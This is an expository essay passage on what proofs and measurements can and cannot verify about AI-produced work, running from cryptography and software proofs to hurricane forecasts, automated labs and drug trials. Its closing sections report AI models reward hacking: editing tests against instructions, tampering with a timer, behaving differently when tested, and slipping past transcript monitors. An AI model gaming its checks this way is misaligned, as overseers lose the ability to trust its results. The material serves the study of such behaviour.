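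Even an exact operation count doesn't give the running time, because a real computer also spends time moving numbers in and out of memory. The number of problems solved by the SAT solvers described earlier depended partly on the computer. In the official results of the 2025 competition, the winner solved 327 problems within the time limit and the runner-up 321. When Yu and colleagues ran the same two programs on their own hardware, the counts were 334 and 331. The top three finished in the same order both times, so the comparison between solvers was fairly robust.

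People can check each answer a solver gives, but they have to measure the solver's speed. A system that runs on the same computer as the timer may be able to influence that measurement.

### Breaking a code and proving it safe

An attack on a cryptographic system can be as easy to check as a pair of factors. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. A skeptic can generate a new key, run the attack on only the public half, and see whether it recovers the secret half. The skeptic has to generate the key because an attacker who supplied it could already know the secret half.

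The Hacker News (2026) reports that people can run this test on HAWK-256, the smallest version. Anthropic estimates that the attack cuts the expected work for that version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. For HAWK-512, the estimate falls from 2¹⁵⁰ steps to 2¹⁰⁸. That is still far too many for anyone to demonstrate the attack, so the claim about HAWK-512 depends on the analysis behind the estimate.

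Showing that a system is secure is much harder, because the claim covers every possible attack, including ones that nobody has thought of. Cryptographers usually prove the weaker claim that anyone who could break the system could also solve a mathematical problem that people believe is hard. A proof checker can confirm that proof, but not that the problem is hard.

Such beliefs can turn out to be wrong. Many results in computer science assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says roughly that certain logic puzzles take exponentially long to solve in the worst case, but OpenAI has refuted it. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the refutation has already led to slightly faster attacks on some of the lattice problems that new encryption standards rely on.

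A security proof also needs a model of what the attacker can do. If the attacker in the model can read and alter messages but cannot time the device's responses, the proof does not cover attacks that use timing.

Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents to prove security properties of the main software library for Signal, the messaging protocol, down to the machine code. One property is forward secrecy, which means that stealing the current keys doesn't reveal past messages. They gave two kinds of proof, each based on a different model. A *symbolic* proof assumes that encrypted messages can be read only with the right key. A *computational* proof treats the attacker as a program with limited time and shows that its chance of success is tiny, provided certain problems are hard to solve.

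The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. People have to trust those 26,000 lines, but this is far better than trusting all 6.5 million.

### Anthropic's lattice papers

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which hides secrets in grids of points with hundreds of dimensions. News Wire's *Anthropic AI finds theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the results and that AI models also wrote the accompanying machine-checked proofs.

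The most prominent result is a quantum computing attack on *structured* lattices, whose regular patterns make encryption more efficient. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, gives the attack's running time as *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, where *n* is the size of each structured component. Experts had believed that these problems got harder much faster as *n* grew. If you ignore all multipliers, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises *n*^(log *n*) from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹ and 2ⁿ from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹².

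The attack does not break the new US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, in practice. They use *n* = 256, so an exponent of log *n* would give 2⁶⁴ steps, which is within reach of large computers. But a multiplier in the exponent can greatly increase that number. With an exponent of 16 log *n*, for example, it becomes 2¹⁰²⁴. The panel says the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the standards. The best earlier attacks need much less computation and are already infeasible.

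The standards also don't grow the way the theorem describes. Their stronger versions keep *n* at 256 and add components instead, which also increases the exponent. So the attack is a real mathematical result, but it is little help in predicting how long anyone's messages will stay private.

The panel expects people to improve the attack soon, and says the key question is whether the improvements will make real systems easier to break. It also gives advice that a proof checker can't evaluate. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, and encourages combining schemes that rest on different mathematics so that a single discovery wouldn't break them all.

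Anthropic also reported finding no better attack on mainstream lattice systems using ordinary computers, and no better attack on unstructured lattices using quantum computers. The panel considers this meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure. I agree, but this evidence differs in kind from the proofs. A failed search is informative only if the model searched hard and reported everything it found, and there is no certificate for either. The panel therefore urges AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they put in.

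### What a proof about software covers

Until recently, proving software correct was too expensive for nearly everyone. For seL4, the operating system core, proving 8,700 lines of code correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from *fuzzing*, in which a test program feeds a library huge numbers of random or altered inputs and checks for crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project automatically turned existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. Claude then had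 to prove that no input could make the tests fail.

Checking a program on all inputs is much harder than checking it on many. A file of only 16 bytes can have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ different contents, and a computer that tried a billion of them every second would need about 10²² years. A fuzzer tests only a sample of these files and may miss the ones that trigger a bug, whereas a proof can cover every file at once by following the program's logic.

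While building the proofs, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One, in the widely used library libexpat, let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them.

Claude's proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, with roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 processor instructions. As with any formal proof, people only need to read the statement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) summarizes the property: each of 239 test programs, given any input under 64 megabytes, exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check.

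This property rules out many of the mistakes that attackers exploit, but it is still narrow. It covers only the parts of a library that the test programs use. It applies to code compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor that few laptops contain, and it relies on a mathematical model of that processor and of Linux.

It also doesn't require the output to be correct. An image library that turned every photograph into a gray square would satisfy it, and so would hospital software that showed a doctor the wrong patient's record. The second mistake is a *logic bug*, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

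A proof can rule out a logic bug if somebody writes down the rule that the bug would break. For file compression, an obvious rule is that decompressing a compressed file must return the original. AI agents proved that their compression program does this for all data under a gigabyte, at every compression level (de Moura 2026, in *Lean*). But a "compressor" that left every file unchanged would also satisfy this rule. In the project with Theorem, Claude instead proved that the compression code inside Linux follows the published description of the file format.

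De Moura suggests an easier way to get a complete specification: write a simple, slow program and ask an AI system for a fast one, with a proof that both always give the same result. In one example, de Moura wrote three lines, and the AI produced 70 lines of faster code and proof. People then only have to understand the simple program. This works well when a simple version exists, but nobody has such a short specification for a hospital's record system.

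### Is the proof about the program that runs?

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked a model to formalize some of the company's software in Lean and got 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, call this good news, but add that such a run doesn't yet show whether the code is correct. When a model translates a program into Lean, its proofs are about the Lean version, so a mistake in the translation can hide a bug in the original.

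The numbers in a program are a common source of such mismatches. *Differential privacy* protects people in a dataset by adding random noise to published statistics. The theory assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them. Lean's developers recount that an attack by Ilya Mironov used this rounding to defeat the protection. Amazon now uses a noise generator with a Lean proof about the generator itself. The generator's users still have to trust the tool that turns the Lean code into the running program.

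Researchers can shrink this gap by proving things about the compiled program, the list of instructions that the processor follows. The Theorem and Signal projects both did so. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof of this kind for x86, the processor type in most laptops and servers. The proof covers a Linux program from start to finish. A compiler bug can't undermine the proof, because it starts from the compiler's output. But if the formal description of the processor is wrong, the proof may not apply to the real processor.

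Proving properties of some parts of a system does not rule out bugs in the rest. Gunton (2026) analyzes a bug in a system whose developers had announced an effort to verify all its core components, and finds that the verification established strong security properties only for certain parts (*On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*).

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would choose AI-written code with a proof over handwritten code, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but doesn't feel much confidence on hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people use the phrase for so many different things. I think both are right, so a hospital should prefer the software with the proof and then ask exactly what was proved.

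### Chips

Chip designers often replace a circuit with a smaller or faster one that should do the same job. For a circuit with two inputs, they can compare the outputs in all four cases. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, so they use a SAT solver. They connect both circuits to the same inputs and use the solver to search for an input that makes the outputs differ. If it finds one, anyone can try that input on both circuits. If no such input exists, the solver can produce a proof of that, which a small program can check.

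The same approach can find faults that depend on rare coincidences. rtlprecheck's *BOOM RISC-V Out-of-Order Core* (2026), which demonstrates an automated tool, describes a bug that the tool's makers planted in a processor design. The processor hangs if an exception and a wrongly guessed branch arrive in the same clock cycle, which never happened in simulation. The tool proved 1,732 of the 1,784 properties it generated for this design. This is only a vendor's demonstration. The high percentage also means little by itself, because one of the 52 unproved properties could be the one that matters.

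AI systems are starting to do verification. Fonseca writes in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that the company Harmonic now uses its AI agent Aristotle to verify hardware as well as software.

A proof about a chip's design applies to a diagram of logic gates, not to the manufactured chips. A signal may arrive too late for the next tick of the clock, the chip may overheat, or a speck of dust may ruin one chip in a batch even though the design is correct. Engineers estimate some of these risks in advance, using models fitted to measurements, and then test the finished chips.

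Those tests are usually independent measurements, because a system that designed a chip can't change what a thermometer in someone else's laboratory reads. But many chips contain their own temperature sensors and self-testing circuits, so an AI system that designs the whole chip would also design some of the instruments people use to judge the chip.

### Proofs that only people have read

Most published proofs are informal, and readers sometimes fill in the missing steps wrongly. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and took months to verify (Anthropic, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, 2026). An earlier version, announced in 1993, had a serious gap that took more than a year to repair.

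An informal proof, like a formal one, is a fixed text that people can recheck later, but it has no sound checker. Referees get tired, trust famous authors and skip steps that look routine. An AI system that learned to write whatever referees accept would have an incentive to make weak steps look routine.

Leading mathematicians also make small slips. De Moura describes how Terence Tao was formalizing one of his own papers when Lean rejected a step that needed *n* − 3 to be greater than zero. Tao had assumed only that *n* was greater than 2, which allows *n* = 3. He added a footnote to the published paper. Peter Scholze had "some small lingering doubts" about the proof that Johan Commelin's team later formalized, but it needed only minor corrections.

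These examples suggest that careful mathematicians are usually right about their main results, even when some details are wrong. It is less clear that the same holds for AI-written arguments, which may be wrong in ways referees aren't used to looking for. If an argument is formalized, a computer can check it, whether or not AI-written arguments are usually right.

### The claims side by side

Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, recommends stating alongside every result the stronger claim that the evidence does *not* support. Li calls sliding from the weaker claim to the stronger one "claim drift". The table lists both claims for the main examples.

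| Claim | What the check covers | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|
| This is the bakery's best plan | The plan and its certificate, by simple arithmetic | Whether the figures for flour and oven time are right |
| A Fourier transform needs about *n*√(log *n*) operations | A Lean proof about all linear circuits | The constant multiplier, and the time on a real computer |
| This solver is faster than that one | Each answer, but not the speed, which people measure | Other computers and other problems |
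| This attack breaks HAWK-256 | A trial on newly generated keys | The cost of attacking larger versions |
| This encryption is secure | A proof that breaking it would solve a certain problem | Whether that problem is hard, and attacks outside the model |
| This library doesn't crash | All inputs under 64 MB to certain test programs, on a modeled processor | Wrong outputs, untested functions and other processors |
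| This program passed its tests | The inputs that somebody tried | Every other input |
| These two circuits do the same job | Every possible input, by a proof about the logic | Heat, timing and manufacturing faults |
| This informal proof is correct | Whatever its readers noticed | Mistakes that its readers missed |

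## Which sciences judge results by measurements an AI system could influence?

No proof can show that a storm will hit Florida or that a drug prevents heart attacks, so in most sciences people judge an AI system's work by measuring outcomes. How much they can trust the measurement depends on who chooses the action, who runs the instrument, and whether the system can change the reading without changing the outcome.

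A good-looking reading can mislead for three reasons that are easy to confuse. Suppose someone on a diet weighs themselves every morning. The scale may be off by half a kilogram in either direction, which is measurement error. They may step on it five times and write down the lowest figure, which is selecting a flattering error. Or they may rest a hand on the sink to lower the reading, which is measurement tampering.

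### Storms that ignore the forecast

A hurricane model only produces forecasts, which cannot change a storm's path. Satellites, aircraft and weather stations then record what the storm does.

After each storm, specialists at the US National Hurricane Center work out its "best track", their final estimate of where its center was and how strong its winds were. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, score every forecast, whoever or whatever made it, by the distance between the predicted position and the best-track position at the same time.

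The center first used AI models in its operations in 2025, after testing them. The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* describes the testing as thorough. The table gives the 2025 season's average track errors, in nautical miles, for the center's official forecasts and Google DeepMind's model.

| How far ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
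|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 2 days | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 4 days | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

At three days, the model's Atlantic error was 18% smaller than that of the official forecasts. At five days, the official forecasts were slightly better there, but that comparison used only 59 forecasts. The model and the official forecasts were about equally accurate on wind strength in the Atlantic, and the official forecasts were better in the eastern Pacific.

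The model did well again in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that through September 6 its track errors at five days were up to 30% smaller than those of the official forecasts, and that the two were equally accurate on strength. Meszaros's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that in October the model predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, when conventional models pointed toward Louisiana. That is only one storm, however, and NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) lists it as the Atlantic's only hurricane of the year.

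Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. That comparison used storms from 2023 and 2024, which were over by the time of the test. Developers who try many versions of a model on past storms can end up choosing one that happened to suit those storms, which would make it look more accurate than it is. The 2025 and 2026 seasons are better evidence because nobody could choose a version by testing it on storms that hadn't formed yet.

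The same scoring also exposes bad models without anyone looking inside them. Local 10 reports that the European forecasting center's AI model was worse at predicting wind strength than a simple estimate from past climate. Its developers introduced a correction in August.

Cangialosi and colleagues call the best track a subjectively smoothed history, which can differ by 5 or 10 miles from where the storm's eye was at a given moment. The center that draws the track also issues the official forecasts, so any bias would probably favor the human forecasters.

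DeepMind's model learned partly from expert records of nearly 5,000 past storms. If the experts consistently underestimate the winds in some kind of storm, the model can learn to forecast the underestimate. Like the weather system with the jammed wind gauge, it could still score well without tampering with anything.

Cangialosi, Martinez and James Franklin, who compiled the 2026 figures, are also co-authors of DeepMind's paper on the model. They have little room for favoritism, since anyone can recompute the distances from the published tracks. Still, the people scoring the forecasts may not be impartial, even though forecasts don't affect the storm.

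The scoring of hurricane forecasts could become less independent if AI systems took on more of the forecasting work. Cangialosi and colleagues believe that forecasts are more accurate while US storm warnings are in force because more data, for example from aircraft, are available then. Specialists now read the live aircraft and satellite data to judge a storm's structure, as Dan Brown, the National Hurricane Center's operations chief, explains in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). An AI system that decided where the aircraft flew and interpreted their data would influence the measurements used to score its own forecasts.

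Whether an AI system can influence its score also depends on which outcome people measure. If they scored storm forecasts by how few lives were lost, a model could score well by exaggerating every storm so that more towns evacuated.

### Proteins predicted before the answer is public

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has tested methods for predicting these shapes every two years since 1994.

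Laboratories that have just worked out a protein's shape, or soon will, give the organizers its sequence of amino acids and hold back the shape. The organizers release the sequence, and groups submit predictions before a deadline, typically three days for automatic servers and about three weeks for teams. Assessors then compare all the predictions with the experimental results, without knowing which group made which prediction.

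To compute one common score, researchers line up the predicted and measured protein shapes and find the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimeter.) The score is the average of the four percentages, so 60%, 80%, 95% and 100% give a score of about 84. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median of 92.4 in 2020, close to the accuracy of the experiments.

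The predictor chooses the protein shape it submits, but other people run the X-ray machines and microscopes. The rules also limit a group's ability to pick whichever model benefits from errors. A group may submit up to five models of a protein, but it must say in advance which one it considers best.

In CASP16, the 2024 round, at least one group correctly predicted the overall fold of each protein domain (a part of a protein that folds by itself). The groups did much worse on RNA molecules that resembled no known structure. These uneven results make the test more convincing than if every group had done well on everything.

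The predictions can sometimes influence the experimental result, though. Andrei Lupas's team in Germany had failed for about ten years to interpret its X-ray data on a protein. In 2020 the team used AlphaFold's prediction as a starting point and solved the structure in half an hour. Starting from a model can pull the result toward that model, so the agreement between prediction and experiment is slightly weaker evidence that the prediction is right. Crystallographers hold back a small part of the X-ray data to test for this.

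### The A-Lab

The A-Lab in Berkeley makes inorganic powders and also decides whether it has made the right ones. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that in 17 days the lab made 41 new compounds out of the 58 it attempted.

People gave the laboratory a list of compounds that computer calculations predicted to be stable. For each one, a machine-learning model proposed up to five recipes based on published recipes for similar materials, and another model chose the temperature. Robots mixed the ingredients, heated them in a furnace, ground up the result and put it in an X-ray machine.

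A crystal scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles, producing a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. Two machine-learning models used this pattern to identify the compounds in the powder. A program then checked their answer by *Rietveld refinement*, which calculates the pattern a proposed structure would produce and adjusts the structure until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. If the target made up more than half of the powder, the laboratory counted the attempt as a success. If not, another algorithm planned a new recipe.

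The A-Lab therefore chose the recipes, ran the instrument and interpreted the reading.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through the A-Lab's results compound by compound and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They looked at 43 compounds, leaving out two that the A-Lab had made with human help. They were impressed by the robots and the choice of recipes, but objected mainly to the interpretation of the X-ray patterns.

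In an *ordered* crystal, two elements occupy separate positions, like brown and white eggs alternating in a box. In a *disordered* one, they are mixed at random over the same positions. The calculations behind the A-Lab's targets assumed ordered arrangements. Leeman and colleagues argue that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered versions that chemists already knew.

An ordered arrangement often adds extra peaks to the X-ray pattern, but they can be faint. If the two elements have similar numbers of electrons, X-rays may not distinguish the arrangements at all. Because nobody was known to have made most of its targets, the A-Lab had no measured patterns of them and used simulated patterns of the predicted ordered structures instead.

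Leeman and colleagues add that a good match with the target is not enough to claim a new material, because the sample may match a known compound, or a mixture of several, just as well. They would require an explanation of why known materials fit the evidence less well.

### The correction

In *Author Correction*, published in *Nature* in 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes among 57 targets. After reanalyzing the X-ray patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the 40 and called the other four inconclusive. Reviewers checked the reanalysis. The success rate fell from 71% to 63%.

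The two sides are counting different things when one reports 36 confirmed compounds and the other reports no new ones. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, point out that the corrected count includes partly disordered versions of a target. The A-Lab could therefore have made 36 of its targets in this looser sense without discovering anything new to chemistry.

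Li makes the same distinction. A self-driving laboratory's results can show that it met its targets under stated criteria, but novelty needs separate evidence.

The A-Lab's mistakes arose when software classified patterns as successes. The robots had put real powder in the machine, which recorded real patterns, and nobody has suggested that the A-Lab tampered with anything.

The laboratory's stopping rule can make such mistakes worse. It keeps trying recipes until the software reports success or the recipes run out. Another attempt may correct a mistaken "failure", but a mistaken "success" ends the search. Suppose a target is impossible to make and the software wrongly reports success on 5% of attempts. The A-Lab tried about six recipes per target, and after six attempts the chance of at least one false success is 26%. These errors make the list of successes too long even if the X-ray measurements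 are accurate.

That calculation treats the errors as independent. If every recipe produces the same disordered compound and the software misreads it the same way each time, the first attempt already produces a false success.

The outsiders could reexamine the results because the X-ray patterns still existed. A pattern can be rechecked like a proof file, but it contains less information. Szymanski and colleagues say that X-rays alone can't settle whether the four inconclusive compounds were present. To find out, somebody would have to measure the powder in another way rather than recheck the same pattern.

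### The same problem by hand

Chemists working by hand run into the same problems as the automated A-Lab. Di Gianluca and colleagues chose 34 compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly so, and tried to make each one by melting its elements together with an electric arc.

Only three formed a predicted ordered structure and were clearly new compounds. Ten formed disordered structures related to the predicted one, and eleven separated into mixtures of other substances. For a compound of hafnium, molybdenum and iridium, the predicted order should have produced an X-ray peak at 23.6 degrees, but no peak appeared there.

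The team later searched the literature more thoroughly and found that chemists had already reported three more of the 34 compounds. One of them, made of yttrium, tin and copper, was in the main catalog of known crystals, but the Materials Project database still labeled it "theoretical", the label the A-Lab had used to pick its targets. So a compound's novelty is also judged through an instrument, in this case a database, that can be wrong.

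Success rates also depend heavily on which compounds people choose. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds in a well-understood chemical family, and another that made none of 15. A high rate alone is therefore weak evidence that a laboratory is good, and a laboratory that chose its own targets could raise its rate by choosing easy ones.

Better software may reduce errors of interpretation. *Dara* (2025) presents a program that automatically tests several explanations of an X-ray pattern instead of one, roughly as Leeman and colleagues wanted. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that every study state whether it reports a design, a material someone has made, a measured property or a confirmed claim.

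### Laboratories run by language models

Language models now also do parts of this work. *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) compares recipes written by people and by language models for known materials and for unreported members of a family of crystals. A model that only writes recipes can affect an X-ray pattern only by changing what goes into the furnace.

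Other systems also analyze the results. Robin, which the research organization FutureHouse announced in 2025, proposes experiments and interprets the data, while people do the laboratory work. It suggested ripasudil, an existing eye drug, as a treatment for a common cause of blindness. Robin couldn't alter what the instruments recorded, but it did choose how to analyze the data. An analyst, human or program, who can choose among several reasonable methods can end up with the one that gives the most flattering result.

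In February 2026 OpenAI and the company Ginkgo Bioworks described a more complete loop. GPT-5 designed mixtures for producing protein outside living cells, Ginkgo's robots tested them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. After the robots had tested more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost of making the test protein had fallen by 40%.

That protein glows, so the robots can estimate how much there is from its brightness. But the brightness also depends on the acidity of the liquid, so a search through thousands of mixtures could, in principle, find one that makes each molecule glow more brightly without producing more protein. Weighing the purified protein from the best few mixtures would reveal this. Nothing suggests that it happened here, and a 40% saving is quite believable.

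*Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* says that predictions of new materials already outnumber syntheses by orders of magnitude. Laboratories therefore have a strong reason to automate the interpretation of X-ray patterns too, since people can't examine them all.

### Drugs that improve the reading

A drug designed by an AI system would usually be tested in a blinded trial. Patients are randomly assigned the drug or a placebo, and neither they nor the staff who assess them know who received which. Hospitals run the instruments, and the AI system can influence the readings only through the drug's effects on the patients.

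This makes tampering with the instruments difficult. It doesn't help if the trial measures the wrong thing.

Trials often use a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement that stands in for what patients care about. Blood pressure, for example, can stand in for strokes, which may take years to occur. With a surrogate, researchers get an answer sooner and with fewer patients.

In the 1980s many doctors treated irregular heartbeats in heart attack survivors. Patients with many irregular beats were more likely to die, and drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed the beats very well. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing the beats saved lives. It first confirmed that the drugs suppressed them in each patient, then randomly assigned the patients to a drug or a placebo.

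The two drugs improved the reading but more than doubled the death rate. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking them had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

The heart monitors worked correctly, and nobody had selected a lucky result. But the drugs acted directly on the heartbeat, so they could make the trace calmer without improving the patients' chances of survival. By the earlier definition, the trace was therefore not an independent measurement of those chances.

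An AI system that searched millions of molecules for the strongest effect on a surrogate would make this mistake more likely, even without access to any hospital. The reason is the same as with the vault, where a stronger search finds more ways to fake the picture.

Death counts are much harder to distort than symptom ratings. Even in a blinded trial, a side effect such as dry mouth may let patients and doctors guess who is taking the drug, which can affect how they rate something like pain but would hardly affect the number of deaths.

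### When the system also changes the records

Suppose a city uses an AI system to reduce unemployment and judges it by the number of people registered as looking for work. The system selects which training courses to offer and also runs the website where people register.

The count of registered unemployed people may fall because people found jobs, or because the registration form became so tedious that people gave up. In the second case, the database would correctly show that fewer people had registered, although just as many were out of work. The system might even have shortened the list by accident, for example by adding questions it needed to match people to courses.

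A household survey by a separate office would catch this. Surveys have unintentional errors, because they reach only a sample of people. A city also usually has several unemployment figures and can announce the most flattering one.

It is also hard to tell whether the system caused a real improvement. If a factory opens nearby, unemployment will fall whatever the system does. A weather forecaster can test predictions against each new storm, but nobody can compare the city with an identical one that doesn't use the system.

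People have exploited this kind of access without AI. In 2011, state investigators in Georgia reported cheating at 44 public schools in Atlanta, involving 178 teachers and principals. Some had erased pupils' wrong answers on state tests and filled in the right ones. The schools were under heavy pressure to raise scores, and the staff judged by those scores handled the answer sheets.

An AI tutor that also wrote and marked the tests could likewise influence the measurements used to judge it. It could raise marks by teaching well, by teaching only what the test covers, or by marking generously. An outside examination would expose generous marking. But if the tutor knew roughly what that examination would contain, its pupils could still do well on it without understanding much else.

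### The cases by class

None of these cases is a closed formal domain, and better instruments would not make any of them one. Each falls into one of the other two classes, depending mostly on who does the measuring.

| Case | Class | What would move it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's hurricane tracks | Independent measurement | Letting the system direct the aircraft or draw the best track |
| Protein shapes in CASP | Independent measurement | Using the predictions to interpret the experiments |
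| The A-Lab's compounds | Measurement the system can influence | Having a separate laboratory identify the powders |
| Arc-melted compounds, made and identified by people | Independent measurement | Letting the system that predicted them read the X-ray patterns |
| Robin's drug experiments | Measurement the system can influence, through the analysis | Having people fix the method of analysis before they see the data |
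| GPT-5's protein mixtures | Measurement the system can influence, through the brightness | Weighing the purified protein |
| A blinded trial that counts deaths | Independent measurement | Letting the system decide which patients' results to include |
| A trial with a surrogate endpoint | Measurement the system can influence, through the drug | Following the patients long enough to count deaths |
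| Registered unemployment | Measurement the system can influence | A household survey that the system can't reach |
| Marks from an AI tutor's own tests | Measurement the system can influence | An outside examination whose contents the tutor can't predict |

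## On which side does research on AI systems fall?

Research on AI systems usually falls on the side of outcomes seen through sensors, although it can look like work on proofs because it happens almost entirely inside computers. A researcher writes code, trains a model, runs a test and gets a number, which is usually a measurement. The number often comes from code that the tested model can access, and people care about it mainly as a proxy for how the model will behave elsewhere.

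Suppose a company announces that its new model solved 400 of the 500 problems in a programming test. People could base several claims on that result.

| Claim | How to find out | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The 400 saved programs pass the tests | Run them again on a clean computer | Closed formal domain |
| The model solves about 80% of problems like these | Try it on new problems of the same kind | Independent measurement, if the model can't reach the scoring code |
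| The 400 programs do what the problems asked | Read them, test them further or prove them correct | Closed formal domain, but only if somebody has written an exact specification |
| The model will save customers time | Watch what happens when they use it | A measurement, which the model may be able to influence |

The first claim is nearly as certain as a proof, but few people care about it for its own sake. The second has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way due to chance alone, even if the 500 problems are a fair sample. The other two need evidence beyond the score.

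A score can mislead even when the system can't touch the scoring code. Keeping the best of many scores can overstate how good a program is, just as a dieter who writes down the lowest of five weighings can understate their weight. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied four search systems that work much like AlphaEvolve. They took the programs with the best public scores on problems from the programming contest site AtCoder and rescored them on the contest's private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, so their public gains didn't carry over. On one problem, one system's program gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while another's lost 1,610 even though its public score had gone up.

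### Models that alter their tests

*Reward hacking* means scoring well in a way that the people who set the task didn't intend. AlphaEvolve did this when it exploited loose evaluators. In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, reported that several leading models were reward hacking on its tasks. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes one case, in which OpenAI's model o3 interfered with the timer that the scoring program relied on.

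METR also tried asking the model to behave better, and Rogero (2026) reprints the results in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*. The model cheated in 80% of attempts with the original prompt, and in 80% again when the prompt included "Please do not cheat." The rate was 70% when METR asked it not to reward hack, and 95% when METR asked it to use only methods the designer probably intended. All the percentages are multiples of five, so METR may have made as few as 20 attempts per prompt, and differences of ten points could easily be chance. Still, none of the requests came close to eliminating the cheating.

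That February, Sakana AI had announced a system for rewriting the code that runs on GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, and reported that it made some programs 10 to 100 times faster. Outsiders ran the code and found that one of the most impressive examples was slower than the original. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the check for correct results.

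In cases like these, somebody has to look at a run and decide whether it was cheating. Zhong and colleagues avoided this by altering the tests for ordinary programming tasks so that they contradicted the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. No program that follows the instructions can pass, so every pass is a violation. The models were told that the instructions took priority and that the tests must not be changed. For the larger projects, the researchers also discarded altered tests that the original solution or the unchanged code would have passed.

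On tasks taken from large software projects, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases when one test had a wrong expected value, and in 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong value, it cheated in 2.9%. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mostly by editing the tests, against instructions. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including code that behaved differently when it detected a test.

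The wording of the prompt made much more difference here than in METR's experiment. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under a strict one, though o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the strict prompt. The strict prompt told the models to stop and explain if they found a flawed test. Having that acceptable alternative may be why it worked better than a plea not to cheat. On the large projects, giving the models an explicit way to hand the task back to a person also cut GPT-5's rate, from 54% to 9%, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

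These rates show that passing a test is weak evidence when it can't be done honestly. They don't measure how often models cheat in ordinary work, because most real tests can be passed honestly. Having another AI model read the transcripts only partly solves the problem. In Zhong and colleagues' trials, such monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42–65% on large projects.

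### The same tests in 2026

Newer models still do this. Rogero works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, but most of the figures in Rogero's survey come from AI companies and outside testers.

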